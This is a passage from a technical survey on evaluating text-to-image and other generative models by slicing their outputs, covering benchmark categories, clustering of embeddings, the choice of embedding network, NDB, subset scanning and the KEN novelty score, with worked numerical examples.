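However, GenEval's automatic judge has stayed the same while the images it scores have changed, and it now fails pictures that people would pass. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this problem benchmark drift in *GenEval 2*, and they built a successor to GenEval to address it. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval's judge had failed and passed 190 of them, including 29 of the 41 failures on colour prompts. The audit didn't cover images that the judge had passed, so it doesn't give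 the judge's overall error rate, but it does show that a low category score may reflect a weakness of the judge and not of the generator.

Other benchmarks use different categories. T2I-CompBench++ has eight. According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), these include the binding of colours, shapes and textures to objects, and positions in two and three dimensions. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) has 2,440 prompts and gives separate scores for agreement with the prompt, rendered text, reasoning, style and diversity.

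GenOlympiad, the very hard benchmark from 2026, has a good example of two current models with almost the same total. Hu and colleagues sort its 801 prompts into nine categories and report the percentage of images that meet every requirement:

| Category | GPT-Image-2.5 | Seedream 5.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text rendering | 30.4 | 19.0 |
| Counterfactual scenes | 23.0 | 24.1 |
| Symbols and diagrams | 20.5 | 18.9 |
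| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 9.9 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 10.4 |
| Consistency across the image | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| World knowledge | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| Latent computation | 6.5 | 20.8 |
| **All prompts** | **14.9** | **15.1** |

Latent computation means the model has to work something out before drawing, as with "23 dice which sum up to 131". GPT-Image-2.5 is probably the better choice for posters, and Seedream might be better for diagrams that require this kind of computation, but the total scores don't help with either choice.

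The categories average about 89 prompts, so two equally good models would typically differ by 5 or 6 points by chance. The gap of 14.3 in latent computation is well beyond that, the gap of 11.4 in text rendering is less certain, and most of the others could be chance. The models also aren't scored on exactly the same prompts, because Hu and colleagues drop a prompt when their judge can't reliably locate the objects in the image, which happens more often with weaker models.

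A change to the system can also raise scores in some categories and lower them in others. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew them, the total score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. Latent computation rose from 6.5 to 55.8, so the image model could draw many of these scenes once GPT-5.6 Sol had done the arithmetic. Spatial reasoning fell from 18.4 to 12.5. That drop may be chance, but if it is real, it can't be seen in the total score.

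### Parts of the world

Labels can also record where a photograph was taken. *DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) used two collections of real photographs of everyday objects, GeoDE and Dollar Street, to test whether text-to-image models perform better for some parts of the world than others. GeoDE divides the world into Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, South-East Asia and West Asia.

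Hall and colleagues prompted the models with an object alone ("car"), with an object and a part of the world ("car in Africa"), and with an object and a country. They compared the generated images with the real photographs from each part of the world. They used precision to measure realism and coverage to measure variety. Coverage is the share of real photographs whose ball contains at least one generated image. They also used CLIPScore to check that the requested object was in the image.

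When the prompt is just "car", the generated images are the same for every region and only the reference set changes. Low coverage for Africa then means that the cars a model generates by default represent few of the cars photographed there.

The generated images were less realistic and less varied for Africa and West Asia than for Europe, and the gaps were larger for some objects than for others. Adding a place name to the prompt wasn't a simple fix, because the images became less varied and showed the requested object less reliably. Hall and colleagues suggest that progress in image quality has made geographic representation worse.

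A follow-up by Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues (2024), *Decomposed Evaluations of Geographic Disparities in Text-to-Image Models*, scored objects and backgrounds separately. In the model they tested, the backgrounds were less realistic than the objects and differed more between parts of the world, which a score for the whole image would not have shown. They then changed the prompts to address this, which raised the variety of backgrounds by 20% on average and by 52% in the worst-served part of the world.

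### What the labels leave out

Slices like these are easy to interpret. A low score for counting suggests what to work on, and the next team can compute the same score for its own model. Because the boundaries exist before the results, nobody can draw them around a bad patch of images afterwards. (An evaluator who searches 1,000 class scores for the worst one is still making a choice after seeing the scores, even if the classes themselves were fixed.)

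However, an evaluator using a fixed set of labels finds only failures that somebody thought to label. The standard list for celebrity faces has 40 attributes, including eyeglasses, hats and heavy makeup, but not face paint. If a new version of a generator ruined face paint, no score for those attributes would reveal it. Similarly, GenEval has no category for rendered text, so a model that garbled every street sign could still get a perfect score. Some other systems search automatically for failures that nobody has listed.

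Longer lists help only up to a point, because forty attributes already make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. PaD detects babies with beards only if both "baby" and "beard" are on the list. Labels can also be too broad, so a generator may score well on dogs but still make bad pictures of dogs at night.

Kim and colleagues take the list of attributes from automatic captions, so no one has to think of every attribute. But they keep only the most frequent words, which leaves out rare kinds of image.

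## Dividing images by clustering their embeddings

An evaluator without labels can use an algorithm to group images by their embeddings. This can find groups that nobody thought of in advance. For example, if painted faces have similar embeddings, they may form their own cluster, which the evaluator can identify by looking at its images.

### How k-means works

The usual algorithm is k-means. The evaluator chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for k centres that make the total squared distance between the images and their centres as small as possible:

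J = Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²

The sum runs over all embeddings x, and c(x) is the centre of the cluster that x belongs to. The algorithm starts with k centres, often the embeddings of randomly chosen images, and alternates between two steps:

1. Assign every image to its nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average of the images assigned to it.

Neither step can increase J, and the algorithm stops when no image changes cluster, but it can stop at a poor solution. Suppose there are four pictures with two numbers each. The first number is 0 for a cat and 4 for a dog, and the second is 0 indoors and 1 outdoors. The best two clusters are cats and dogs, with J = 1. But if the algorithm starts with the two cats as centres, the indoor dog joins the indoor cat and the outdoor dog joins the outdoor cat. The centres move to (2, 0) and (2, 1), and the algorithm stops there with J = 16. Evaluators therefore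 run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest J.

Assogba and colleagues chose k-means for Ravel because its one setting is easy to understand and it works well on large collections. It also tends to produce clusters of fairly similar size, which are easier to display. They note that any clustering method makes mistakes near the borders between clusters, so Ravel also plots the clusters on a map where users can check the neighbours.

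### Which images to cluster

The evaluator can either cluster only the real images and assign each generated image to the nearest centre, or cluster the real and generated images together. The toy case from the first section shows the difference. The real cats are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the real dogs are at (10, 0) and (11, 0). The generator makes two good cats, at (0, ½) and (1, ½), and two bad images, at (5, 8) and (6, 8).

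The two clusters of real images have centres at (0.5, 0) for cats and (10.5, 0) for dogs. The bad image at (5, 8) is slightly closer to the cat centre, and the one at (6, 8) is slightly closer to the dog centre. Two nearly identical failures therefore end up in different clusters, where each looks like an isolated outlier.

Clustering everything together with k = 3 gives one cluster of cats, one of dogs, and one that contains only the two bad images. The third cluster is easy to notice because it has no real images in it. But k has to be large enough, because with k = 2 the best solution groups the bad images with the dogs.

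Ravel clusters real and generated images together, so the clusters depend on the generator. A new model's images move the centres, and an evaluator has to match the clusters up again before comparing the two models. Clusters built from real images alone stay the same for every model, and an evaluator who uses them can still catch strange images by recording how far each one is from its nearest centre. In the toy case, the bad images are 9.2 units from the nearest centre, while the real images are 0.5 units from theirs. Running k-means again on just the distant images would group similar failures.

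### How many clusters

We can't choose the number of clusters, k, by minimising J, because the lowest possible J keeps falling as k grows and reaches zero when every image has its own centre. For about 100,000 images, Ravel's users might choose 250, 500 or 1,000 clusters.

If half of those images are generated, each of 250 clusters contains 200 generated images on average. Twenty ruined pictures of face paint would be only 10% of such a cluster, so its score would still dilute them, though less than the overall score does. With 1,000 clusters, the average is 50 generated images, and the same twenty pictures would make up 40% of their cluster. But smaller clusters have noisier scores. If the true precision is 0.9, the standard error is about 0.02 with 200 generated images and 0.04 with 50.

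Even a large k doesn't guarantee that a rare kind of image gets its own cluster. Suppose a cluster contains m unusual images and n ordinary ones, and the averages of the two groups are a distance D apart. Giving the unusual images their own centre lowers J by

mn/(m + n) × D².

Separating 100 unusual images from 9,900 ordinary ones at a distance of 5 reduces the sum of squared distances that k-means minimizes by 2,475. Halving another cluster of 10,000 images, spread in a bell curve with variance 1 along some direction, reduces it by about 6,400, even if both halves show the same kind of picture. Halving the second cluster therefore gives the larger reduction unless the unusual images are more than about 8 units from the ordinary ones, so k-means can miss rare failures.

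Hierarchical clustering does not require choosing a single k. In one common version, Ward's method, every image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger raises J the least. The same formula gives the increase. The merges form a tree, so an evaluator can start with a few large clusters, whose scores are fairly precise, and move down to smaller ones where something looks wrong.

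Later steps in building the tree can't undo a bad merge, and 100,000 images have about 5 billion pairs to compare. Forming 1,000 clusters with k-means and building the tree from those takes far fewer comparisons, but any rare group that k-means has already put in a larger cluster stays hidden.

### Checking whether the clusters are stable

A cluster that appears from only one starting point probably shouldn't be trusted much. The simplest test is to rerun k-means with new random seeds and see whether the same images end up together.

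To compare two runs across the whole clustering, the evaluator can count the pairs of images on which they agree, meaning that both runs put the pair in the same cluster or both separate it. With 1,000 clusters of equal size, this count is misleading because two unrelated clusterings would still agree on about 99.8% of pairs. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this chance agreement, so unrelated clusterings score about 0 and identical ones score 1.

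For a single cluster, a more useful measure is its overlap with its best match in the other run. The overlap is the number of images in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them. If a cluster of 100 images shares 80 with a cluster of 120, the overlap is 80/140, or 0.57.

Rerunning the algorithm with new seeds only tests whether the clusters depend on its random starting point. To test whether they depend on which images were sampled, the evaluator draws new images, computes new centres, and sorts a third set of images twice, once with the old centres and once with the new ones. A cluster can be useful even if its two versions overlap little. For example, dogs may shade gradually into wolves, so the border between the two clusters moves each time. High overlap doesn't guarantee that a cluster is meaningful either, since a group such as "brown things on grass" could come back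 every time.

### What the embedding leaves out

The embedding is probably the main source of error. An evaluator can rerun k-means if it started badly, or add clusters if the division is too coarse, but no algorithm can recover information that isn't in the embedding. If a good image and a ruined one have the same embedding, every clustering puts them in the same group.

*Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) presents a method for generating images whose embeddings are close to that of a given real photograph. With an older CLIP encoder, one of the results was a wolf with broken anatomy, which suggests that this encoder captures little about how an animal's body fits together. Clustering with it would put the broken wolf among the normal ones, so the clusters wouldn't help anyone find it, though someone looking through the wolves might still spot it.

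A defect can also be present in the embedding but too weak to affect the clusters. K-means adds up squared differences over all the numbers in the embedding, so a large change caused by a hat can outweigh a small one caused by a frown. In the face experiments of Kabra and Balakrishnan, Inception embeddings were very sensitive to hats but barely sensitive to wrinkles or frowns. Clusters made from these embeddings will probably separate people with hats long before they separate expressions.

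Training the network on faces doesn't reliably solve this. A network that classifies faces by race, age and gender was especially sensitive to hair length but missed blurred eyes, noses and mouths. A face recognition network did detect the blur and was much less sensitive to hair length. In each case, the embedding mostly contained the information required for the task the network was trained on.

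*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* explains why embeddings are especially likely to miss flaws in image quality. A network that recognises objects learns to produce the same output for a sharp dog and a blurry dog, and it usually averages over all positions, which removes much of the layout. *Gram-MMD* (2026) makes a similar point about texture, and takes its features from the network's middle layers instead of the last.

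Some of this loss is useful for clustering, though. An evaluator who wants to know how well a generator makes images of dogs needs the sharp and blurry ones in the same cluster. So it makes sense to form the clusters with an embedding that captures content, then score the images in each cluster with a different network that is sensitive to quality.

### Inception and its replacements

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran the largest early comparison of embeddings in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They collected 100,000 images from each of 41 generators, which covered CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants looked at single images and judged whether each was real or generated, giving 207,000 answers. A generator's human error rate is the share of wrong answers, so a higher rate means more convincing images.

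Diffusion models, which build a picture up from noise in many steps, had the highest human error rates on every dataset except faces, where they were level with GANs. Yet FID often ranked GANs above them. On every dataset except CIFAR-10, none of the common scores computed with Inception correlated strongly with the human error rate. Stein and colleagues also tested whether diffusion models scored worse on FID because their images lacked variety, but differences in variety didn't explain the mismatch.

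Scores computed with DINOv2, a large CLIP model or MAE agreed with people much better than scores computed with Inception. DINOv2 learns without labels, by producing similar embeddings for different views of the same picture, and MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Heatmaps of which parts of a picture affected the Fréchet distance suggest why Inception did badly. With Inception, the important areas in pictures of faces were usually outside the face, and in bedrooms they were often a single object. With CLIP they were mainly the largest objects or facial features, and with DINOv2 they covered both the main objects and the overall structure.

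This is good evidence for replacing Inception when ranking generators by realism, but Stein and colleagues didn't test clusters, and the best network for ranking may not be the best for clustering. MAE is a likely example. Its distances agreed well with human judgments, but its embeddings depend more on textures and other low-level features than on which object is in the picture. Its clusters might group images by texture, which would make them hard to name. Training a network without labels also doesn't guarantee that its scores will agree with people. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) reports that with SimCLRv2, another network trained without labels, no score had more than a negligible correlation with human judgments.

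### One embedding is not enough

Later work showed that DINOv2 embeddings also fail to capture some visible flaws. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to match the DINOv2 embeddings of real photographs. On a scale where fresh real photographs score 1, training lowered the generator's distance from the real training images from 1.81 to 1.01. The generator was nearly perfect by this measure, and its lizards became hard to tell from photographs, but its typewriters still had implausible keyboards.

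So the failure was confined to some regions, and the embedding didn't reveal it. This is a harsh test, because ordinary generators aren't trained against DINOv2. Feng and colleagues now average the score over 14 networks. Their generator scores 1.30, compared with 2.05 for the best earlier one, so a gap remains. An evaluator could likewise repeat the clustering with several embeddings and examine the clusters that appear with only one.

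Yang and colleagues measured how far an improvement under one network carries over to others. They trained copies of the same generator, each to lower the Fréchet distance in a different embedding space, and checked them with CLIP, which none of the copies had trained on:

| Trained with | FID | CLIP distance (real photographs = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 3.31 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 |
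| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 |

Training with DINOv2 made the FID worse but brought the generated images much closer to real ones, as measured with CLIP. Training with Inception greatly improved the FID but reduced the CLIP distance very little.

Evaluation should therefore use a network that the generator hasn't used. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) tests generators trained with features derived from Inception or DINOv3 and treats CLIP as the strictly independent check, since DINOv2 comes from the same family as DINOv3. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) does the same for SeFi-Image, a generator built on DINOv2 features. Its own method did worse than two alternatives on CMMD, a score based on CLIP (0.602 against 0.559 and 0.579, where lower is better), a result that reporting only a DINOv2 score would have omitted.

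The choice of embedding doesn't always change the conclusion. When Lee and Kim repeated their analysis of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DINOv2, they again found that the largest difference from COCO was the generated images' simpler compositions. With any reasonable network, a difference across the whole set is probably easier to find than a defect in one small region.

DINOv2's advantage over Inception clearly depends on the collection of images. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* compared how well several distances reproduce human rankings, where a correlation of 1 is perfect. Across nine generators and a set of real images, the DINOv2 distance did better than FID, which uses Inception features (0.78 against 0.65), but across six generators in another collection, FID did better (0.77 against 0.66). Instead of using recognition features, the paper's own method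 turns each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096 and compares how often the codes and neighbouring pairs of codes occur. Its correlations were 0.87 on the first collection and 0.83 on the second. With so few generators, small differences between these correlations don't mean much.

Even the version of a network can matter. *GPIC* (2026) compared DINOv2 models of four sizes, with and without registers, which are extra inputs that reduce abnormally large values in the features. The Fréchet distances changed, but the ranking of generators stayed much the same. A stable ranking doesn't guarantee similar clusters. Multiplying every number in the embeddings by ten doesn't change the k-means clusters, but a few very large numbers can dominate the distances k-means uses to form them.

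### Comparing the clusters of two embeddings

Evaluators can also look directly for images that one embedding groups together and another doesn't. Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, developed a method for this called SPEC. It takes n images and fills one table with the similarity of every pair under the first embedding and another with their similarity under the second. It then computes

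Λ = (K₁ − K₂)/n,

where K₁ and K₂ are the two tables, and finds the eigenvectors of Λ with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every image a weight, and the images with large weights form a group that is tight under the first embedding and loose under the second.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 images have similarity 1 to each other under the first embedding and 0 under the second, and the tables are otherwise the same. The group's eigenvalue is 99/10,000, which is roughly its share of the images. Jalali and colleagues prove that the method can isolate such a group if it is well separated under the first embedding and only weakly connected under the second. They also show how to calculate the eigenvectors without building the full tables, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of images. In one example, they compare CLIP and DINOv2 on photographs of faces.

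SPEC doesn't show which embedding is right. But before using one to judge a generator, someone who cares about face paint can run SPEC on real photographs and check whether either embedding groups the painted faces together.

### Whether people describe clusters correctly

Clustering groups images without describing what they have in common, so a person has to work that out. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people do this correctly. The task was to identify the kinds of COCO photographs on which an object-detection model failed, so the study did not involve an image generator.

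The study used two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, which cluster embeddings and also take the model's errors into account. A baseline picked photographs at random from the model's mistakes. Each method produced 20 slices, covering airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each saw the top 20 images from 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they described a group of images on which the model seemed to fail. Three students described each slice, giving 180 descriptions.

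Johnson and colleagues then looked for more photographs matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 descriptions:

| Method | Correct descriptions | Images that fit the description (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
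| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's slices led to correct descriptions significantly more often, in the statistical sense, than random sets of mistakes did. People found both algorithms' slices easier to describe, but this was a poor indicator of whether the description was correct. Descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

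Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. A slice may contain 20 failed photographs of skis in deep snow while leaving out many that the model handled well. Someone viewing the slice correctly sees skis in deep snow but wrongly concludes that the model has trouble with them. Plain k-means doesn't use errors to form clusters, so it avoids this problem. But an evaluator who looks only at the worst images in a cluster of generated pictures can make the same mistake.

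People also disagreed about what they saw. The three people describing each slice gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, including one they all recognised as broccoli on pizza, and three different descriptions for 30%. The study was small, with fifteen students and one detector, and generated images may be easier or harder to describe. Still, it seems wise to have several people describe each cluster independently and to show them similar images from outside it. Johnson and colleagues recommend searching for examples that contradict a description, because existing tools mostly retrieve examples that support it.

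## Finding types of image produced too often or too rarely

The simplest measure of a slice is how many images fall into it. If 1% of real faces wear sunglasses but only 0.2% of generated faces do, the generator makes sunglasses too rarely, even if the few it makes look perfect. An evaluator can look for such differences by counting the images in each cluster, searching through combinations of attributes, or comparing the embeddings of real and generated images directly, without first dividing them into types.

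### Counting the images in each cluster

Richardson and Weiss (2018), in *On GANs and GMMs*, count images in clusters and call their score NDB, for the number of statistically different bins. It takes four steps:

1. Run k-means on the real training images to get K clusters.
2. Put each generated image in the cluster with the nearest centre.
3. For each cluster, compare the share of all real images that fall in it with the share of all generated images that do, and test whether the gap is larger than chance would explain.
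4. Count the clusters that fail the test and divide by K.

For the test, let Np and Nq be the numbers of real and generated images, and Pp and Pq the shares of each that fall in the cluster. P is the share when the two sets are pooled. If both sets come from the same distribution, the gap Pp − Pq has a standard error of

SE = √(P(1 − P)(1/Np + 1/Nq)).

Dividing the gap by SE gives a z-score. By chance alone, it lies beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

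Suppose a cluster of faces with sunglasses contains 200 of 20,000 real images and 150 of 20,000 generated ones. The shares are 0.0100 and 0.0075, and the pooled share is 0.00875. The standard error is √(0.00875 × 0.99125 × 0.0001) = 0.00093, so z is 0.0025/0.00093 = 2.7 and the cluster counts as different. With 180 generated images in the cluster instead of 150, z would be 1.0 and the cluster would not count as different. If each set had only 2,000 images, with 20 real and 15 generated ones in the cluster, z would be 0.85, so the test would not detect the same 25% shortfall.

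Even a perfect generator fails the test in about 5% of clusters. With 200 clusters, that is about ten failures, so finding ten "different" clusters is not evidence of a problem.

Richardson and Weiss tried this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with 20,000 images from each model. They compared several GANs with a much simpler model, a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the pixels of a face as a draw from one of many bell curves. The table gives the percentage of clusters that differ from the training images:

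| Images | K = 100 | K = 200 | K = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training faces | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Real test faces | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Gaussian mixture | 21 | 12 | 16 |
| WGAN-GP | 42 | 32 | 27 |
| WGAN | 76 | 66 | 62 |
| DCGAN | 68 | 69 | 65 |
| BEGAN | 94 | 85 | 82 |

The training faces score below 5%, probably because they were also in the reference set, which makes the two samples more alike than independent ones would be. The test faces score above 5%, with differences in 12 of the 100 clusters, while chance would produce about 5, give or take 2. CelebA's training and test photographs therefore seem to differ slightly, so the score of real test images is a fairer target for a generator than 5%.

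The GANs are far from that target. BEGAN puts too many or too few images in nearly every cluster, and Richardson and Weiss show example faces from clusters that it overfilled and underfilled. This is a big practical advantage over FID, because anyone can see from the underfilled clusters which types of face the generator produces too rarely.

The paper starts training the mixture model from k-means clusters, and NDB also uses k-means, so the model's win may seem unfair. Richardson and Weiss reply that the model has no information about the clusters used for the test or how many there are. When they started the training differently, the model's scores were slightly worse but still better than those of most GANs.

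NDB also works on pixels rather than an embedding. Richardson and Weiss wanted to avoid the blind spots of a network trained for another task, and they show that their clusters correspond to things like glasses, hats, pose, skin shade and contrast. Clustering pixels is plausible for small images of faces with the eyes always in the same place, but it would probably work badly for photographs of kitchens. The test doesn't depend on pixels, so an evaluator can run the same four steps on embeddings.

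The NDB score depends on the number of images because it counts every statistically significant gap, however small. With 2 million images in each set, a cluster with 1.00% of the real images and 0.98% of the generated ones would fail the test (z = 2.0), though a difference that small would rarely matter. Increasing the number of clusters, K, makes small gaps harder to detect because each cluster then contains fewer images. This is probably why WGAN-GP appears to improve from 42% to 27% as K grows. NDB scores are therefore comparable only when K and the numbers of images are the same. Richardson and Weiss's code also computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two lists of shares, which measures how far apart they are without a cutoff for significance.

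### Searching through combinations of attributes

Unlike a cluster, which may be hard to describe, a group defined by attributes comes with a description, such as "young men with hats". But attributes combine into so many groups that searching them is difficult. Subset scanning searches for the group whose frequency differs most from what is expected. *Domain-Agnostic and Multi-Level Evaluation of Generative Models* (Tadesse, Ogallo and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare generated samples with training data. The experiments are on molecules, but the calculation needs only a table of attributes, so it would work the same way for faces.

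The method pools the generated and real samples and labels each one 1 if it is generated and 0 if it is real. If e is the generated share of the pool, the odds that a randomly chosen sample is generated are e/(1 − e), which is 1 when there are equal numbers of each. The null hypothesis is that these odds are the same in every subgroup. The alternative is that they are q times as high in one subgroup. The model makes too many samples of that type if q is above 1 and too few if q is below 1.

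For a subgroup of N samples, G of them generated, the score is

max over q of [G log q − N log(1 − e + qe)].

This is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the alternative explains the labels than the null. The best q is the odds observed in the subgroup divided by the expected odds. Suppose 80 of 100 faces with hats are generated and e is 0.5. The observed odds are 80/20 = 4 and the expected odds are 1, so q is 4 and the score is 80 log 4 − 100 log 2.5 = 19.3. A group of only ten faces, all of them generated, scores 6.9. Large groups with a clear excess therefore score higher than tiny groups with an extreme one.

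The search uses an algorithm that Zhang and Neill (2016) adapted in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* to find groups of people whose risk a classifier misjudges. A set of allowed values for each attribute defines a subgroup, such as "age under 20 or over 60, and wearing a hat". An attribute with five values has 31 non-empty sets (2⁵ − 1), so four such attributes allow 31⁴, or about 920,000, subgroups, and a fifth raises this to 28.6 million.

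The algorithm avoids checking them all by changing one attribute at a time. It holds the other attributes fixed, ranks the five values of the chosen attribute by how strongly each points to an excess, and considers only the top one, the top two, and so on. A mathematical property of the score guarantees that the best set is one of these five, so the algorithm doesn't have to try all 31. It cycles through the attributes this way until the score stops rising. Because it can get stuck at a group that no single change improves, it repeats the search from several random groups and keeps the best result. It usually finds a good answer but isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

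A search through a million groups will always find one that looks unusual, so an ordinary p-value for that group would be much too small. *Automated Supervised Feature Selection for Differentiated Patterns of Care* (Wanjiru, Tadesse et al., 2021) describes the usual remedy, a parametric bootstrap. The evaluator draws new random labels as if the null hypothesis were true, repeats the entire search and records the best score. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of these scores at least as high as the real one. The comparison is fair because each simulated search has as many chances to find an unusual group as the real search did.

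In one of the molecule experiments, Tadesse and colleagues pooled 10,000 molecules from a generator called GCPN with 10,000 from its training set. The scan found that GCPN produced too many light molecules (below 258.1 daltons) that dissolve fairly well in fat. GCPN had produced 88.8% of the 5,228 molecules in this group, compared with the 50% expected under the null hypothesis, so q was about 8. The odds that a molecule came from GCPN were 14 times as high inside the group as outside it (95% confidence interval 12.8 to 15.3). The search took about nine seconds. The reported p-value is 0.0, which must mean that no simulated score was as high as the real one.

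Another experiment compared two molecule generators, GraphAF and GCPN, with each other rather than with training data. The scan found that GraphAF produced 87.8% of the molecules with low scores for resemblance to drugs, and GCPN produced the rest. For someone designing drugs, this is more useful than either model's overall score.

The search is more reliable at detecting an excess than at measuring its size, because it picks the group that looks most extreme. Zhang and Neill ran their scan on half of each dataset, then checked the groups it found against the other half. The errors there were in the same direction but smaller.

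The groups' descriptions can also be long and awkward. Zhang and Neill subtract a penalty for complicated definitions, which in one case cut a group from five attributes to three while its score fell only from 17.0 to 16.0. Another approach is to scan fewer attributes. In *Model-free feature selection to facilitate automatic discovery of divergent subgroups*, Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues (2022) kept about 20 of 109 attributes in a set of insurance claims, and the scan found nearly the same group 16 times faster. But keeping too few attributes can weaken the results. When Wanjiru and colleagues kept only 10 of 42 attributes in hospital records, the scan found groups with a clearly weaker excess, and it took 25 attributes to match the full scan.

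### Comparing embeddings without clusters

*An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models* (Zhang, Li and Farnia, 2024) introduces Kernel-based Entropic Novelty (KEN), a method designed to find the types of image that a generator makes more often than they occur in a reference set. KEN needs neither clusters nor labels. It compares the two sets of images by subtraction, under one embedding. Jalali and colleagues later used a similar subtraction in SPEC to compare two embeddings of the same images.

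KEN measures the similarity of two embeddings x and y as

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)).

This similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for embeddings much further apart than σ, a distance the evaluator chooses. For this kind of similarity, each image x can be represented as an arrow φ(x) of length 1, so that the dot product of two arrows equals the similarity of their images. The arrows for images of the same type then point in nearly the same direction, and those for images of very different types are nearly perpendicular.

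For the generated images, KEN averages the matrices φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ to get a matrix C_X. It does the same for the reference images to get C_Y, and then computes

Λ = C_X − ηC_Y,

where η is a number that the evaluator sets, usually 1. The results come from the eigenvectors of Λ, which are the directions that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and from their eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it does so.

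An example with two types shows why the eigenvalues measure differences in frequency. Suppose every cat image has the arrow (1, 0) and every dog image has (0, 1). Cats make up 70% of the generated images but only 40% of the real ones. Then C_X has 0.7 and 0.3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and C_Y has 0.4 and 0.6. With η = 1, the difference Λ has 0.3 and −0.3 on its diagonal, and these are its eigenvalues. The eigenvalue for the cat direction, 0.3, is the excess of cats, 70% − 40%.

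If a type makes up a share ω of the generated images and γ of the reference images, its eigenvalue is ω − ηγ. This is positive only if the type is more than η times as common among the generated images as among the reference images. With η = 2, the cats' eigenvalue is 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.1, so they no longer count as an excess.

To summarise the positive eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … in one number, Zhang and colleagues add them up to get S and compute

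KEN = Σ λᵢ log(S/λᵢ).

This is the total excess multiplied by the entropy of the excess types, so it grows when there are more of them. In the example with cats and dogs, the only positive eigenvalue is 0.3, so S is 0.3 and the score is 0.3 × log 1 = 0. A generator with one badly overproduced type can therefore have the same score as a perfect generator. With real photographs the score wouldn't be exactly zero, because images of one type differ and produce several eigenvalues. An evaluator looking for failures should look at the eigenvalues themselves.

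Two excess types do raise the score. Zhang and colleagues tested this with points in a plane. Their reference set had four clusters, and their simulated generator placed half of its points in each of two new clusters. Both eigenvalues were about 0.5. The formula gives a score of log 2 = 0.69, and the score measured from the sampled points was 0.74. With four new clusters, the measured score rose to 1.40.

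A high KEN score isn't necessarily good, despite the word "novelty" in the name. If the aim is to reproduce the training set, any type of image generated more often than it appears there is an error. Zhang and colleagues compared 12 CIFAR-10 generators with their own training images. StyleGAN2-ADA had the lowest KEN score (2.50) and the best FID (3.61), while GGAN had the highest KEN score (3.03) and a poor FID (40.22).

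### When types overlap

The claim that an eigenvalue equals an excess frequency depends on the types being well separated. Images of one type have to be close together compared with σ, and the centres of different types have to be far apart.

If the cat and dog arrows have similarity s instead of being perpendicular, the positive eigenvalue in the example becomes 0.3 × √(1 − s²). This is still 0.30 when the centres are 3σ apart, but it falls to 0.24 at a distance of σ and to 0.14, less than half the true excess, at 0.5σ. KEN would thus underestimate a generator's preference between similar types of image, such as dogs over wolves.

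Variation among images of the same type can also make the estimated frequencies inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on these errors, but it weakens quickly as the embedding gets longer. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, if each number varies within a type by just a hundredth of σ, the bound on the sum of squared errors is about 0.74. That is nearly useless for frequencies that add up to 1, so the evidence that KEN works on real images comes mostly from experiments.

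A difference in variety can look like a difference in frequency. Suppose koalas make up 10% of both sets. Half of the real koalas are in trees and half are on the ground, and the arrows for the two groups are perpendicular, but the generator always puts koalas in trees. Koalas in trees then get an eigenvalue of 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, although the overall share of koalas is right. This failure is worth finding, but someone who sees only "koalas" in the images may conclude that the generator makes too many of them.

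For each eigenvector, Zhang and colleagues display the images with the largest weights, as in SPEC, and in the image experiments the types were easy to recognise. Among generators trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, they found that InsGen produced more images of people in sunglasses than LDM, and that StyleGAN2 produced more images of children than VDVAE.

### Swapping the two sets

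The calculation above finds types that the generator makes too often. To find types it makes too rarely, the evaluator swaps the two sets and computes C_Y − ηC_X. In the example, dogs have the positive eigenvalue, 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so their share of the generated images is 30 percentage points too low. With η = 1, the swapped matrix is the original with its signs reversed, so the evaluator can use the negative eigenvalues of Λ from the first calculation to identify the types made too rarely. With any other η, the evaluator has to repeat the calculation.

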